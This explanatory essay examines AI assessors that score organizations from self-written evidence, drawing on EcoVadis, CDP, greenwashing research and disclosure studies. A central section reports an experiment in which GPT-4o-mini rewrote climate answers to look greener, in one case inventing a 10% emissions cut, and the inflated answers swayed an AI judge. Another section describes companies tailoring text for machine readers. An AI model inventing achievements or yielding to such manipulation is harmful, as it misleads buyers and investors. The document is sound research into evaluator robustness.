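# AI assessors judging organizations from evidence those organizations wrote themselves

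## What it means to judge an organization from its own documents

An AI assessor is a language model that gives an organization a score, grade or verdict, either on its own or as an agent with search tools. Much of its evidence usually comes from the organization being judged (the assessed party), which chooses the documents and writes them with the reader's verdict in mind. Such material is strategic self-disclosure. Economists and auditors have argued for decades about how much weight it deserves, and the same question now applies to AI assessors.

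EcoVadis (2026), which rates suppliers' sustainability for the businesses that buy from them, is a good example. The supplier answers a questionnaire and uploads up to 55 files to support its answers, such as policies, procedures, reports and certificates. Machine learning tools scan the files for passages that support each answer, analysts decide what to accept, and the supplier receives a score from 0 to 100. An answer without a supporting document earns no points. Under the standard weights, 79% of the score on each theme is based on what the supplier uploaded, though some of this, such as certificates, originally came from third parties. The other 21% is based on what the press, NGOs and government databases have reported. EcoVadis also adjusts for company size and country.

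Suppose the supplier is a metal-stamping plant with 300 workers. The assessor's file contains a signed safety policy, slides from a training course, a certificate that names its issuer, and a table of accident figures. The assessor can't observe the plant, and it can't determine from the file whether the guards stay on the presses during the night shift, whether the foreman logs every injury, or which documents the supplier chose not to upload. EcoVadis normally makes no site visit. It sends outside auditors only to a small number of suppliers that look risky, for instance because of their country or because some of their documents seem suspicious.

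EcoVadis guards against some of this. Its analysts use a plagiarism tool to help find documents that a supplier produced just for the rating, and they flag falsified certificates on the scorecard for buyers to see. But EcoVadis also has to treat a missing document as a sign that the supplier has no working system on that point, and an absence of bad news as a sign that the system works. It concedes that some suppliers act without writing things down, and that news coverage depends on how freely people in a country can speak. An AI assessor scoring the same file has to decide how to interpret missing documents and an absence of bad news, even if its instructions don't cover this.

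### Judges and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes a reply to the text it receives. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to grade a text or choose the better of two. It receives criteria, the item to grade and sometimes a reference answer, and it returns a score, label or ranking, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*).

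*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses judging as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is any context the judge receives with it, and ŷ is the verdict. For the stamping plant, x is the supplier's file and C is the scoring guide. If the decisive fact is in neither, and the model did not learn it in training, the judge has to decide without it.

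An assessing agent works in a loop. It takes an action, records the result, and uses it to choose the next step or reach a verdict. It could look up a supplier's certificate number in the issuer's register, search court records, or compare the supplier's accident table with a labor inspectorate's data. This helps only where such records exist. A web search also turns up the supplier's own website and press releases, so an agent can read much more material that all comes from the supplier. You et al. compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, but those benchmarks mostly measured agreement with people's preferences rather than how well a judge finds missing evidence.

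Organizations already use AI both to assess others and to prepare the evidence on which they are assessed. At EcoVadis, models retrieve passages and find news, but people still decide the ratings, and at least two analysts review each one. BNP Paribas (2025) describes how its relationship managers use AI to assess clients' environmental, social and governance performance. Greenly's *Leverage AI to secure your Ecovadis reporting* advertises a tool that scans a company's policies, action plans and figures to help it answer the EcoVadis questionnaire. Tincello's *AI Eases Climate Reporting, but Human Oversight Remains* (*Newsweek*, December 2026) reports that large companies are handing much of their climate reporting to AI agents. The figures that go into those reports are often rough. Of more than 56,000 companies in EcoVadis's network, only 4% reported using primary data from suppliers to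 calculate their supply-chain emissions. The others rely heavily on industry averages and estimates from spending, which an EcoVadis executive told Tincello can understate emissions by up to a factor of three. An assessor may therefore see a precise-looking figure that is badly wrong even though nobody meant to deceive.

### Three ways a self-written file misleads

If four workers were hurt at the stamping plant last year, the supplier could write that nobody was, which would be false. It could report a sister plant's clean record and leave this plant out, and every sentence would be true. Or it could write that it "maintains a rigorous commitment to a zero-accident workplace", which may also be true but gives a buyer no information about injuries.

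Outright falsehood is probably the least common of these. In *Detecting Greenwashing*, a survey of 61 works on the automated analysis of climate claims, Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025) treat Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions data as an exception. More often, they write, a company leaves its data alone and presents itself in a misleadingly positive light. Both are forms of greenwashing, which means making an organization look more environmentally responsible than it is. The survey cites a 2022 sweep by Australia's consumer regulator that found misleading environmental claims at 57% of 247 businesses.

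The US Supreme Court considered omissions from company documents in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the UN's shipping body adopted a 0.5% cap, to take effect by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were contracting for less storage, its shares fell 41%, and an investor sued. The Court held unanimously that the antifraud rule at issue covers lies and half-truths (which "state the truth only so far as it goes") but not pure omissions. The securities regulator can still pursue a company that omits what its filings must contain. But a document can leave out something investors would badly want to know without breaching the antifraud rule, so the absence of fraud does not show an assessor that the account is complete.

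*Addressing greenwashing risks in support of sustainable investments* (2026), a note from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, lists two kinds of flattering wording, exaggeration and vagueness, alongside cherry-picking and omission. These practices partly overlap with what psychologists call paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression. ESMA warns that readers can be misled whatever the company intended, and Calamai and colleagues think many cases come from error or clumsy communication by companies trying to follow the standards.

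Wording is the easiest of the three to catch from the text alone. A reader can check whether each sentence specifies who has to do what, by when and at how many sites. Even so, Calamai and colleagues found that software identified climate topics and sorted types of claim almost perfectly, but was much worse at telling specific commitments from vague ones. Many of the models in that literature are small by 2026 standards, so newer ones may well do better. The harder obstacle is that the human annotators often disagreed about the right label.

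An assessor who knows what a complete file contains can sometimes see that an organization has been selective, for example when the accident table covers only one of two plants or the baseline year has changed since the last report. But the assessor can't tell from this what the missing information would show, and will not notice omissions that no checklist covers.

An assessor who reads only an organization's own documents can spot a false statement only if it contradicts something else in the file or could not possibly be true. Catching a plausible, consistent lie takes ground truth, meaning a record of what the organization did that does not depend on its own account, such as an inspector's log or a court judgment. Researchers also lack the ground truth they need to measure how well lies can be detected from text. Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases,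 so nobody can say how often a text-only detector catches actual greenwashing. They propose building such a dataset from the findings of regulators, courts and investigative journalists.

### How much a claim should move the assessor

Economists sort statements by what stops the speaker from lying. Cheap talk is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject their colleagues' claims that such talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and that it is never credible. Whether to believe it depends largely on whether the speaker gains from misleading the listener. A supplier has little reason to lie about preferring small orders, since orders of the wrong size would hurt it too, but it would say it cares about safety whether or not it did.

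Verifiable disclosure is a statement that the organization may withhold but cannot falsify without being found out. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, trace the formal version to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which the sender must tell the truth but may leave some of it out. In the model, the sender's message is a set of possibilities that has to include the real one. If the plant had four injuries, it may report "four", "fewer than ten", or nothing informative, but not "fewer than two".

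Most files mix claims the reader can check with claims the reader can't, and a rule about evidence can make an uncheckable claim checkable. EcoVadis credits an answer only if a document supports it, so a company that says "we have a safety policy" must supply the policy to get credit. The reader can then verify that the policy exists, but still can't tell from the file whether anyone follows it.

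The likelihood ratio puts a number on what a piece of evidence is worth. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the organization is good, divided by the probability of seeing it if the organization is bad. To use it, write the starting belief (the prior) as odds and multiply:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assessor thinks a supplier is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 90% of good suppliers and 60% of bad ones claim to have a safety policy. Out of 50 good suppliers and 50 bad ones, 45 good and 30 bad would make the claim, so the claim raises the assessor's belief that the supplier is good from 50% to 60%. Now suppose the assessor instead has evidence the supplier did not produce, such as the result of an unannounced check of the presses that 90% of good suppliers and only 10% of bad ones pass. A pass raises the same starting belief to 90%, because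 good suppliers are 9 times as likely as bad ones to pass the check but only 1.5 times as likely to claim a policy.

| Evidence | Seen if good | Seen if bad | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 50% | Belief after, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier claims a safety policy | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| Supplier passes an independent check | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 69% |

The figures are invented, but two things follow from the arithmetic whatever the figures are. First, good suppliers are equally likely to produce the evidence in both rows. All of the difference comes from how often bad suppliers produce it too, so an impressive document is worth little if a bad supplier could easily have written the same one. Second, multiplying ratios is legitimate only when each piece of evidence adds something new. Ten documents that restate one safety policy are close to one piece of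 evidence. An assessor that treated them as ten separate ones would multiply 1.5 by itself ten times and arrive at 98% on the strength of a claim that most bad suppliers make. (EcoVadis reports that in its own data the number of documents a supplier submits has no correlation with its score.)

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out true. An assessor that gives each of the 75 suppliers with a policy claim a 60% chance of being good is calibrated, since 45 of them are good. An assessor that gave all 100 suppliers 50% would also be calibrated, but it would be useless for choosing between them. That is one reason test designers also use scoring rules, which grade each stated probability against the outcome. Calibrated skepticism means discounting a source by as much as its record and incentives warrant,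 and no more.

### What the two errors cost

If a buyer's assessor treats the policy claim as if it were the independent check, it gives all 75 organizations that make the claim a 90% chance of being good. The buyer then signs them all up expecting seven or eight bad ones and gets 30.

The damage grows once suppliers work out what the assessor rewards. A plant manager with a fixed budget can buy machine guards or hire someone to write a better policy. A credulous assessor rewards the policy, which puts careful plants with poor paperwork at a disadvantage. As more bad suppliers make the claim, their 60% rises towards the good suppliers' 90% and the ratio falls towards 1, at which point the claim carries no information. LLM judges may be especially easily swayed by good prose. Chehbouni and colleagues review evidence that these judges often blur separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance,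 and substitute their own reading of a criterion for the one in the prompt.

An assessor that ignores everything suppliers write discards useful evidence. It leaves all 100 suppliers at 50%, although the claim, weak as it is, separates a group of 75 at 60% from a group of 25 at 20%. Blanket distrust also discourages disclosure. Collecting accident data takes staff time, and publishing it gives critics and lawyers material to use against the supplier. An honest supplier will accept these drawbacks if disclosure can improve its standing, but has much less reason to if it can't.

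One-sided distrust is worse, and probably easier to fall into. The assessor discounts a company's good news because the company has an interest in reporting it, but believes the bad news because nobody would invent it. Each step sounds sensible, but unless the assessor also gives some credit for candor, the plant that publishes its four injuries and what it changed afterwards loses points that it would have kept by publishing nothing. Some companies already keep quiet about their environmental record, a practice called greenhushing, which Calamai and colleagues attribute to growing regulation and the risk to reputation. An assessor that could only mark companies down for what they disclosed would give them another reason to keep quiet, and would have less evidence to assess the following year.

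## A language model scores corporate climate questionnaires and their embellished versions

An organization can now use a language model to write a file that makes it look better. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had one small language model score companies' answers to a climate questionnaire, rewrite 100 of the answers to look greener, and then score the rewrites.

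The questionnaire comes from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which asks companies every year about their emissions, plans and progress. CDP scores the answers and publishes an A-List of the companies it considers leaders. Chuang and colleagues used 1,416 European companies' 2022 answers to two of the questions. Of these companies, 147 were on the A-List. One question asks about targets for cutting total emissions, the other about targets for cutting emissions relative to the company's size, and both ask for progress so far.

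### Rating and comparing the answers

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from July 2024. Chuang and colleagues showed it only the answer, with instructions to consider accuracy, specificity, completeness and clarity, to ignore length and irrelevant material, and not to be misled by greenwashing.

The model scored answers in two ways. In the first, it rated each answer from 1 to 5. The score is the average of all five digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, rather than the single digit it printed, so an answer with 60% on 4 and 40% on 3 scores 3.6. In the second, the model compared each answer with 24 others drawn at random, and the score is the expected share of wins, from 0 to 100. Comparing takes 24 queries per company instead of one, so the model rated all 1,416 companies but ran the comparisons only for the 147 on the A-List and 147 of the rest.

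The ratings separated the two groups better when the prompt included an example of an answer that deserved a 5, but a second example made no clear difference. *Chitchat with AI* (Hang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found the same need for a baseline with CDP answers from 2010 to 2020. A model reported steady improvement over the years when it had all of Bloomberg's questionnaires together, but when it graded them one at a time, the scores weren't comparable and the trend disappeared.

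Chuang and colleagues conclude that both methods separate the leaders from the rest fairly well. At the best cut-off on the rating scale, the share of A-List companies scoring above it was 44 percentage points higher than the share of other companies. For the best version of pairwise comparison, the difference was 45 points. If the two groups were the same size, a cut-off with a difference this large would sort about 72% of companies correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

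Only about one in ten of the 1,416 companies is on the A-List. Suppose that 70% of A-List companies and 26% of the others score above the line (only the 44-point gap comes from the experiment). Then 103 A-List companies and 330 others would be above the line, so a high score would raise the chance that a company is on the list from 10% to 24%. This would help somewhat in deciding which files to read first, but it is far too weak to judge a company by.

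Some of the shortfall arises because CDP looks at dozens of questions and the judge saw only two. A company with excellent targets could have missed the A-List for some other reason, so Chuang and colleagues think their figures may understate how well the judge does.

### What agreement with the A-List is worth

The larger problem is that the A-List itself depends on how companies describe themselves. CDP's *Scoring Introduction 2023*, which covers the year after the answers in the experiment, says that neither CDP nor its scoring partners verify the information in individual responses, and CDP's *Full Corporate Scoring Introduction 2024* repeats this. Companies earn many of the points by describing the right processes and procedures, and the 2023 guide warns that a score is not a comprehensive measure of how sustainable a company is. Accounting Today reports that university researchers who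 went through a decade of emissions data submitted to CDP found companies whose figures didn't add up.

CDP uses outside evidence near the top of its scale. To make the 2023 A-List, a company needed third-party verification of all its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, which come from its own operations and the energy it buys. It also needed verification of at least 70% of its emissions in one category of Scope 3, which covers the rest of its value chain. CDP then checked the candidates against RepRisk, a commercial database that tracks public criticism of companies, and asked its local offices about bad news. A steering committee made the final decision. A company that failed any of these reviews dropped to an A-minus.

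A company gets close to the A-List mostly through its own answers, though the list isn't based on them alone. When GPT-4o-mini agrees with the list, much of that agreement comes from both assessments relying on the same answers. A company that wrote persuasively about a plan it did not intend to fund could do well on both. Testing whether high scorers also pollute less would require emissions data from another source.

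Hang and colleagues' benchmark is even further from what companies did. They had a model write a scoring guide from each year's answers, then merge the 11 guides into one. To check the merged guide, they compared its rankings with those from the yearly guides and found moderate to strong agreement. This shows that merging preserved most of the order, but not that the order was right, because the companies' own answers had shaped the standard. The 2010 guide gives a point for any mention of climate or sustainability in a company's overall strategy. In the merged guide, the transparency item carries 4 of the 20 points but has a placeholder where its scale should be.

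### A hundred answers rewritten

For the second experiment, Chuang and colleagues drew 100 companies at random from outside the A-List and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite their answers. They told the model the company wanted to be on the A-List, and asked it to make the answer more specific, clear and complete and to use terms that made the company seem more environmentally driven. One version of the rewrite had no limits, a second had an instruction not to present plans as completed actions or targets as results, and a third had that instruction plus a requirement to keep the original word count.

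One company had written: "The target is to %25 decrease refrigation gas consumption on the cooler." A second, garbled sentence tied this target to Scope 2 emissions. The three rewrites show how the embellishment grows as the limits come off:

- With accuracy and length both fixed, the answer became two tidy sentences with the same content. The target was now "strategically set", but the company promised nothing new.
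- With only accuracy fixed, the model added that the company was "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies" and optimizing its processes, and closed with some lines about environmental stewardship.
- With no limits, it also reported that the company had already cut its refrigeration gas consumption by 10%. The original contains no such figure.

The second rewrite arguably follows the letter of its instruction but not the spirit. The instruction ruled out turning plans into achievements, but the rewrite adds new technologies that the original didn't mention even as plans. All three rewrites also keep what looks like a mistake, which is counting refrigerant leaks from the company's own coolers as Scope 2. Such leaks normally count as Scope 1, and Scope 2 covers purchased energy. The original's poor English might make a reader wonder whether the company understood its own target,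 and the rewrites remove that warning sign.

The scores moved as follows:

| | Original | Accuracy and length fixed | Accuracy fixed | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 5) | 2.96 | 3.20 (+0.24) | 3.52 (+0.56) | 3.59 (+0.63) |
| Average pairwise score (0 to 100) | 48.2 | 50.8 (+2.6) | 58.7 (+10.5) | 61.8 (+13.6) |
| Distance from A-List, rating | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Distance from A-List, pairwise | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

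The last two rows show how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other group's distribution, as a fraction of the whole scale.

### Is the judge robust?

Chuang and colleagues call the judge quite robust, as long as the rewrites stay roughly truthful. With both limits, the average gain was small on either scale. Even without limits, only 7% of answers gained 1.5 points or more on the rating, and none rose from 1 to 4.

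They also point out, though, that these small gains make weak companies look much like strong ones. The A-List led by a distance of 0.17, which is about 0.7 points because the 1-to-5 rating scale is four points long. A gain of 0.63 points covers nearly all of that lead.

On this measure, rewording alone closed about a third of the gap between the groups on the rating and a quarter on the pairwise scale. Rewrites that had to stay accurate but could be any length closed 82% of the gap on the rating and 54% on the pairwise scale, and rewrites with no limits closed 88% and 67%. Pairwise comparison held up better mainly because it had originally separated the groups more. When hardly any gap is left, the likelihood ratio of a high score is close to 1, so a buyer using the ratings to find climate leaders would learn almost nothing from them, even though few scores had moved far.

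Some of the gain from rewording may be deserved. The grammar and spelling fixes were especially common for companies based outside English-speaking countries, and the judge had instructions to reward clarity. If it had marked the refrigeration company down for bad English, the rewrite may have corrected a score that was too low. But some rewrites under the strictest limits replaced useful information with platitudes or buried it in jargon, and the average score still went up.

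The condition with accuracy fixed and length free is probably the closest to what a careful company would do. Inventing a 10% cut is risky, because company officers have to sign off on the answers and an auditor could catch it, whereas adding a sentence about optimizing processes carries almost no risk. The results for this condition are hard to interpret, because several of the rewriter's supposedly accurate answers contained made-up percentages and actions. Chuang and colleagues had no expert labels showing which answers these were, so they can't say how much of the 0.56 came from vague additions and how much from falsehoods. A judge that sees only the text can't be expected to catch the falsehoods, but it should have given little credit for unspecified "advanced technologies".

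Among the rewrites, each 10% increase in length was associated with about 0.125 extra points. To test whether the judge was rewarding length itself, Chuang and colleagues pasted each original answer in twice, and most of the scores fell. They conclude that the gains came from content. But a doubled answer is visibly defective, so this test is weak evidence about padding that looks new. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different automated scoring system, where duplicating a response lowered its score, adding a paraphrase of the question's scenario made almost no difference, and only new, meaningful content raised it. The rewriter's extra sentences fall somewhere between these cases because they are new and look like content but commit the company to nothing that anyone could check.

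The experiment also doesn't test what happens when A-List companies rewrite their answers. It compares their original answers with rewritten answers from other companies, but in practice A-List companies would have the same tools. Using them might restore part of their lead, though perhaps not much, since the lowest-scoring answers gained the most and most rewrites reached no higher than about 4 regardless of their original score. If every company rewrote its answers, scores would probably cluster near the top, and readers would learn less from them about any of the companies.

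### Newer judges and longer documents

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a recent one. In the closest test, reported in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs of answers to exam-style questions in medicine, law, science and other subjects. One answer in each pair contained a planted error. They then rewrote both answers in a more polished style, or padded the flawed one to about twice its length, to see whether the judges still picked the correct answer.

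On 245 hard questions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right answer both before and after polishing in 16% of cases, compared with 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. With padding, the figures were 11% and 85%. The gap overstates how much more easily polish sways the older model, because GPT-4o-mini also got most of these questions wrong in their plain form. Li and colleagues had also selected questions that at least one judge failed, which puts weak judges at a disadvantage. But the stronger model kept most of its right answers when the presentation changed, so if the climate experiment were rerun on a current model, rewording would quite possibly raise scores less.

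The judges did poorly on omissions. Li and colleagues also built a harder set of answer pairs, without using the judges' mistakes to select them. In 30 of these pairs, the worse answer left out an important qualification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the better answer 37% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38% and GPT-4o-mini 52%, while guessing would give 50%. Thirty pairs is too few to rank the judges, but the best judge overall was clearly not the best at noticing what was missing. This is worrying for company reports, because leaving something out is safer than lying about it and doesn't make the text read any worse.

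Company reports are also much longer than two questionnaire answers. In an exploratory test, *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) deleted a disclosure from each of 20 real company filings and measured how much a model's investment judgment changed. When the model read only an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), deleting clearly adverse news made its judgment slightly more favorable. When it read the complete filing, the deletion made no measurable difference, although the model could find the disclosure in all 20 filings when asked. This is early evidence, because the effect in the excerpts was small and appeared only in the most capable of the open-weight models. But it suggests that a judge that does well on short answers may give the same bad news less weight in a 200-page report.

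Style can still affect the verdict. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT rated research abstracts in a complex style more favourably than expert evaluators did, though the evidence is correlational. Training might reduce this effect. In *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*, Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rank sustainability claims from concrete actions to ambiguous statements. It did better than standard methods in tests across different categories of claim. A model like this could mark down the refrigeration company's "advanced energy-efficient technologies" for vagueness.

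### Companies already write for machine readers

Chuang and colleagues worry about an arms race in which companies put their effort into beating the AI judge through their writing. Something similar began well before LLMs. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied the annual and quarterly reports that US companies file with the securities regulator. Automated downloads of these filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that companies expecting more machine readers filed documents that were easier for software to parse. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in machine readability. Other downloads had no such relationship.

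Easier parsing is harmless and probably helpful, but some companies also changed which words they used. In 2011 two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that count as negative in financial documents, and it became widely used in trading software. Cao and colleagues found that companies likely to have many machine readers began to avoid the listed words only after 2011. The same companies didn't change their use of words that an older, general-purpose dictionary classed as negative. Better news alone should have made both kinds of negative word rarer. The timing and the choice of words suggest that the companies were adjusting to the software.

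This doesn't show that the companies hid anything, or that the software's users lost money as a result. A company can report a loss accurately without using the words on the list. But an algorithm that counted those words would have recorded a more positive tone when only the vocabulary had changed. According to Cao's abstract of the published version, the effect was stronger among companies that needed outside financing, which gain more from a favorable reading, and among those facing less risk of litigation, for which a favorable tone is less risky.

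LLMs make this kind of adjustment easier, and a company may not have to ask for it. White (2026), in *Greenwashed AI reports were judged as credible*, reports that the language in corporate sustainability reports researchers had ChatGPT write ranked high on measures of greenwashing, but human readers still found the reports credible. Esade's *GenAI and ESG* describes research by Elizabeth Blankespoor that has detected AI-written text in all the major types of corporate disclosure. Some documents also contain text aimed specifically at automated readers.

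Companies have good reason to consider AI readers. Researchers at HHL Leipzig examined the server logs of five large German companies and counted almost five million automated visits to their online reports, more than 30% of them from ChatGPT, according to USTP's *Study* on AI-optimized reporting. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) advises investor-relations staff to publish annual reports as structured web pages, because AI tools cited companies that did so about three times as often as companies that relied on PDFs. Answers about those companies were also more accurate, 71% against 54%, which IR Impact attributes to outside sources playing a smaller part. That helps someone looking up last year's revenue, but an assessor checking whether the company's account is true needs those outside sources, and a well-formatted report may lead it to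 rely on them less.

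## Do sustainability reports track what companies do?

The CDP experiment couldn't show whether companies with better answers also pollute less. Accounting researchers have worked on a version of this question since 1980. They score what companies write about the environment and compare the scores with measures such as toxic releases, fines or an outside rating. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016) reviews this literature. Some studies found that better performers disclosed more, some found that worse performers did, and some found no relationship.

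### Two theories of who writes more

Under voluntary disclosure theory, companies that perform well disclose more. A company that has cut its pollution gains from telling investors and can support the claim with figures that a dirtier rival would have to fake. Because faking is risky, the rival discloses little or nothing.

Legitimacy theory leads to the opposite prediction, that companies with worse environmental records write more about the environment. A company needs regulators, neighbors and customers to tolerate what it does, and a bad record puts it under pressure to explain itself. It responds by writing about its environmental policy and its concern for nature, which may be cheaper than changing its operations.

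The best-known evidence for the first theory is *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008). The researchers scored what 191 firms from the five most polluting US industries had chosen to publish in their environmental and social reports or on their websites. Their scoring index followed the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which issues widely used standards for sustainability reports. Firms with better environmental performance scored higher, but only legitimacy theory could explain some of the patterns they found.

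*The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Patten, 2002) is the paper usually cited on the other side. As Cho and colleagues describe it, Patten compared the environmental passages in 131 US firms' 1990 annual reports with the firms' toxic releases in 1988. Firms with worse records disclosed more, after controlling for size and industry. The 1988 figures became public in 1990, so heavy polluters had a new reason to explain themselves. The relationship was stronger in industries not known for pollution, perhaps because a bad record brings firms in those industries attention they don't normally get.

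An earlier study by Patten (1992) better isolates why companies disclose. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, other petroleum companies disclosed more environmental information. The increase depended partly on a company's size and on whether it owned a share of Alyeska, the consortium that ran the Alaskan pipeline. The extra disclosure was probably a response to public pressure, since the spill was not evidence that these companies had become cleaner or dirtier.

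### How the measure can decide the result

Clarkson and Patten may both have been right about their own samples, because they counted different things. Suppose two paper mills each report on the same 11 topics. The cleaner mill gives company-wide figures on ten of them and a vague paragraph on the last. The dirtier mill gives figures on three and vague paragraphs on eight. If a figure with its caption takes 50 words and a vague paragraph takes 200, the answer to "who discloses more?" depends entirely on the unit:

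| What the researcher counts | Cleaner mill | Dirtier mill | Who discloses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics mentioned | 11 | 11 | Neither |
| Topics with company-wide figures | 10 | 3 | Cleaner mill |
| Words | 700 | 1,750 | Dirtier mill |

The mills are invented, but in *The Relationship between Sustainability Performance and Sustainability Disclosure*, Hummel and Schlick found much the same pattern in 195 listed European companies' disclosures for 2011. They looked at 14 topics, including energy use, waste and workplace safety. They counted a topic as high-quality disclosure if the company gave a company-wide figure that met the GRI's minimum requirements, and as low-quality if it provided anything else on the topic. Better performers had more high-quality disclosure and worse performers had more low-quality disclosure, so each theory was right about one kind of disclosure.

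The two halves of this result are not fully independent. Each topic could count only once, so a company with more high-quality items had less room for low-quality ones. The performance figures also came from the companies themselves, so a company that falsified its energy use would have appeared to both perform well and disclose well. About two-thirds of the companies had paid an outside party to check their reports, and Hummel and Schlick found the same pattern in those companies and in the rest. They also searched RepRisk's database for criticism of the unchecked companies' disclosures and found no cause for concern. Widespread falsification therefore seems unlikely, though these checks would have missed lies that nobody had discovered.

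The choice of documents also matters. Annual reports can include legally required statements about lawsuits and clean-up costs, and polluters have more of both to report. Researchers who count these statements could therefore find that worse performers disclose more, even if no company was trying to improve its image. Clarkson and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only voluntary disclosures.

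Performance is no easier to measure. A plant that generates 10,000 tons of toxic waste and recycles 90% of it has a better recycling rate than one that generates 500 tons and recycles 10%, but it leaves more waste unrecycled (1,000 tons versus 450). Delmas and Doctori Blass show in *Measuring corporate environmental performance* that companies' ratings change significantly depending on whether the rater uses toxic releases and legal compliance or the quality of environmental policy and disclosure. Ratings of the second kind already include disclosure, so a study that uses them to test whether disclosure matches performance is partly comparing disclosure with itself.

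Measurement is probably only part of the explanation, though. A 2007 study by Ling applied Clarkson's framework to 74 US firms and found that worse performers disclosed more. Clarkson and other colleagues found the same in 2011 among 51 Australian mining and manufacturing firms.

Cho and colleagues pooled the 16 studies that reported enough statistics, covering 2,672 companies. The average correlation between disclosure and performance was 0.013, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Judging by the reported p-value, the true average could plausibly be between about −0.09 and 0.11. At either end of that range, the amount a company discloses would account for only about 1% of the differences in performance.

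The individual results varied much more than expected by chance. Cho and colleagues grouped the studies by country, industry, disclosure measure, performance measure and decade of the data, and only the decade helped explain the variation. This is some evidence against the idea that the studies disagreed because they used different measures, but a test with 16 studies could easily miss a real effect.

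An average near zero could also hide a U-shaped relationship between performance and disclosure. Dawkins and Fraas (2011), studying 363 US firms, and Meng and colleagues (2014), studying 533 Chinese firms, found that the best and worst performers both disclosed more than those in the middle. If that holds generally, an assessor should take a long report as a sign that the company performs unusually well or unusually badly, but can't tell which from the length alone.

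### Reported reductions and actual emissions

Researchers can't tell whether a company's disclosures give an accurate picture by counting them. They need a case where they can see both what the company reported and what it did.

The US Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry let companies report reductions from individual projects without reporting their total emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared what electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. As a group, the participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas the utilities that stayed out of the registry lowered their emissions. Taking part had no significant effect on how a utility's carbon intensity changed.

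Every entry in such a registry could be accurate. A utility might refit one power station, report the saving correctly, and burn more coal at its others. An assessor that gave credit for taking part, or for the size of the reported reductions, would have rated the wrong group of utilities higher. It would have had to ask for each utility's total emissions. Asking for specific figures wouldn't have helped, because the entries already had them.

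In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Marquis, Toffel and Zhou measured this kind of selection in 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. For each company, they compared the share of its relevant environmental impacts that it disclosed with the same share weighted by the damage each impact did. Suppose a company discloses eight of its ten impacts, but those eight cause only 20% of its damage. The unweighted share is 80%, so its report looks 60 percentage points more complete than it is.

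The more damaging companies were less selective in what they disclosed, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny and more exposure to global norms. Hiding their worst impacts may have been harder and riskier because outsiders already knew where to look. An assessor could therefore reasonably be more suspicious of gaps in the report of a company that gets little scrutiny. The assessor still needs to know which impacts matter in the industry. General knowledge can provide some of this, since anyone assessing a cement maker should expect to see emissions from its kilns, but the weights in the study came from estimates of damage that a company's own report wouldn't normally contain.

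Commercial ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters, don't necessarily track what companies do. Investment funds use these scores to choose stocks. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, examined US funds that called themselves ESG funds between 2010 and 2018. The companies in these funds had worse records of complying with labor and environmental law than the companies in other funds run by the same managers. They were more likely to disclose their carbon emissions voluntarily, but they emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue.

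ESG scores help explain how this could happen, because Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that they rose with the quantity of voluntary disclosure but had no such relationship with compliance records or actual carbon emissions. Compliance records are also incomplete, since they omit violations that inspectors don't find. Even so, an AI assessor trained to reproduce ESG scores could agree closely with professional raters while making the same mistake of rewarding disclosure.

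### How language models measure vagueness

If the amount of text is such a poor guide to what companies do, researchers can measure how much of it is vague. Until recently they had to pay people to read the reports, which limited most studies to a few hundred companies.

ClimateBERT is a language model adapted to climate text. It is what Mousavian Anaraki, Croce and Basili (2025), in *Large language models for sustainability reporting*, call an encoder-only model, which classifies text but doesn't write any. Such models work best on short passages, so researchers give them a report one paragraph at a time.

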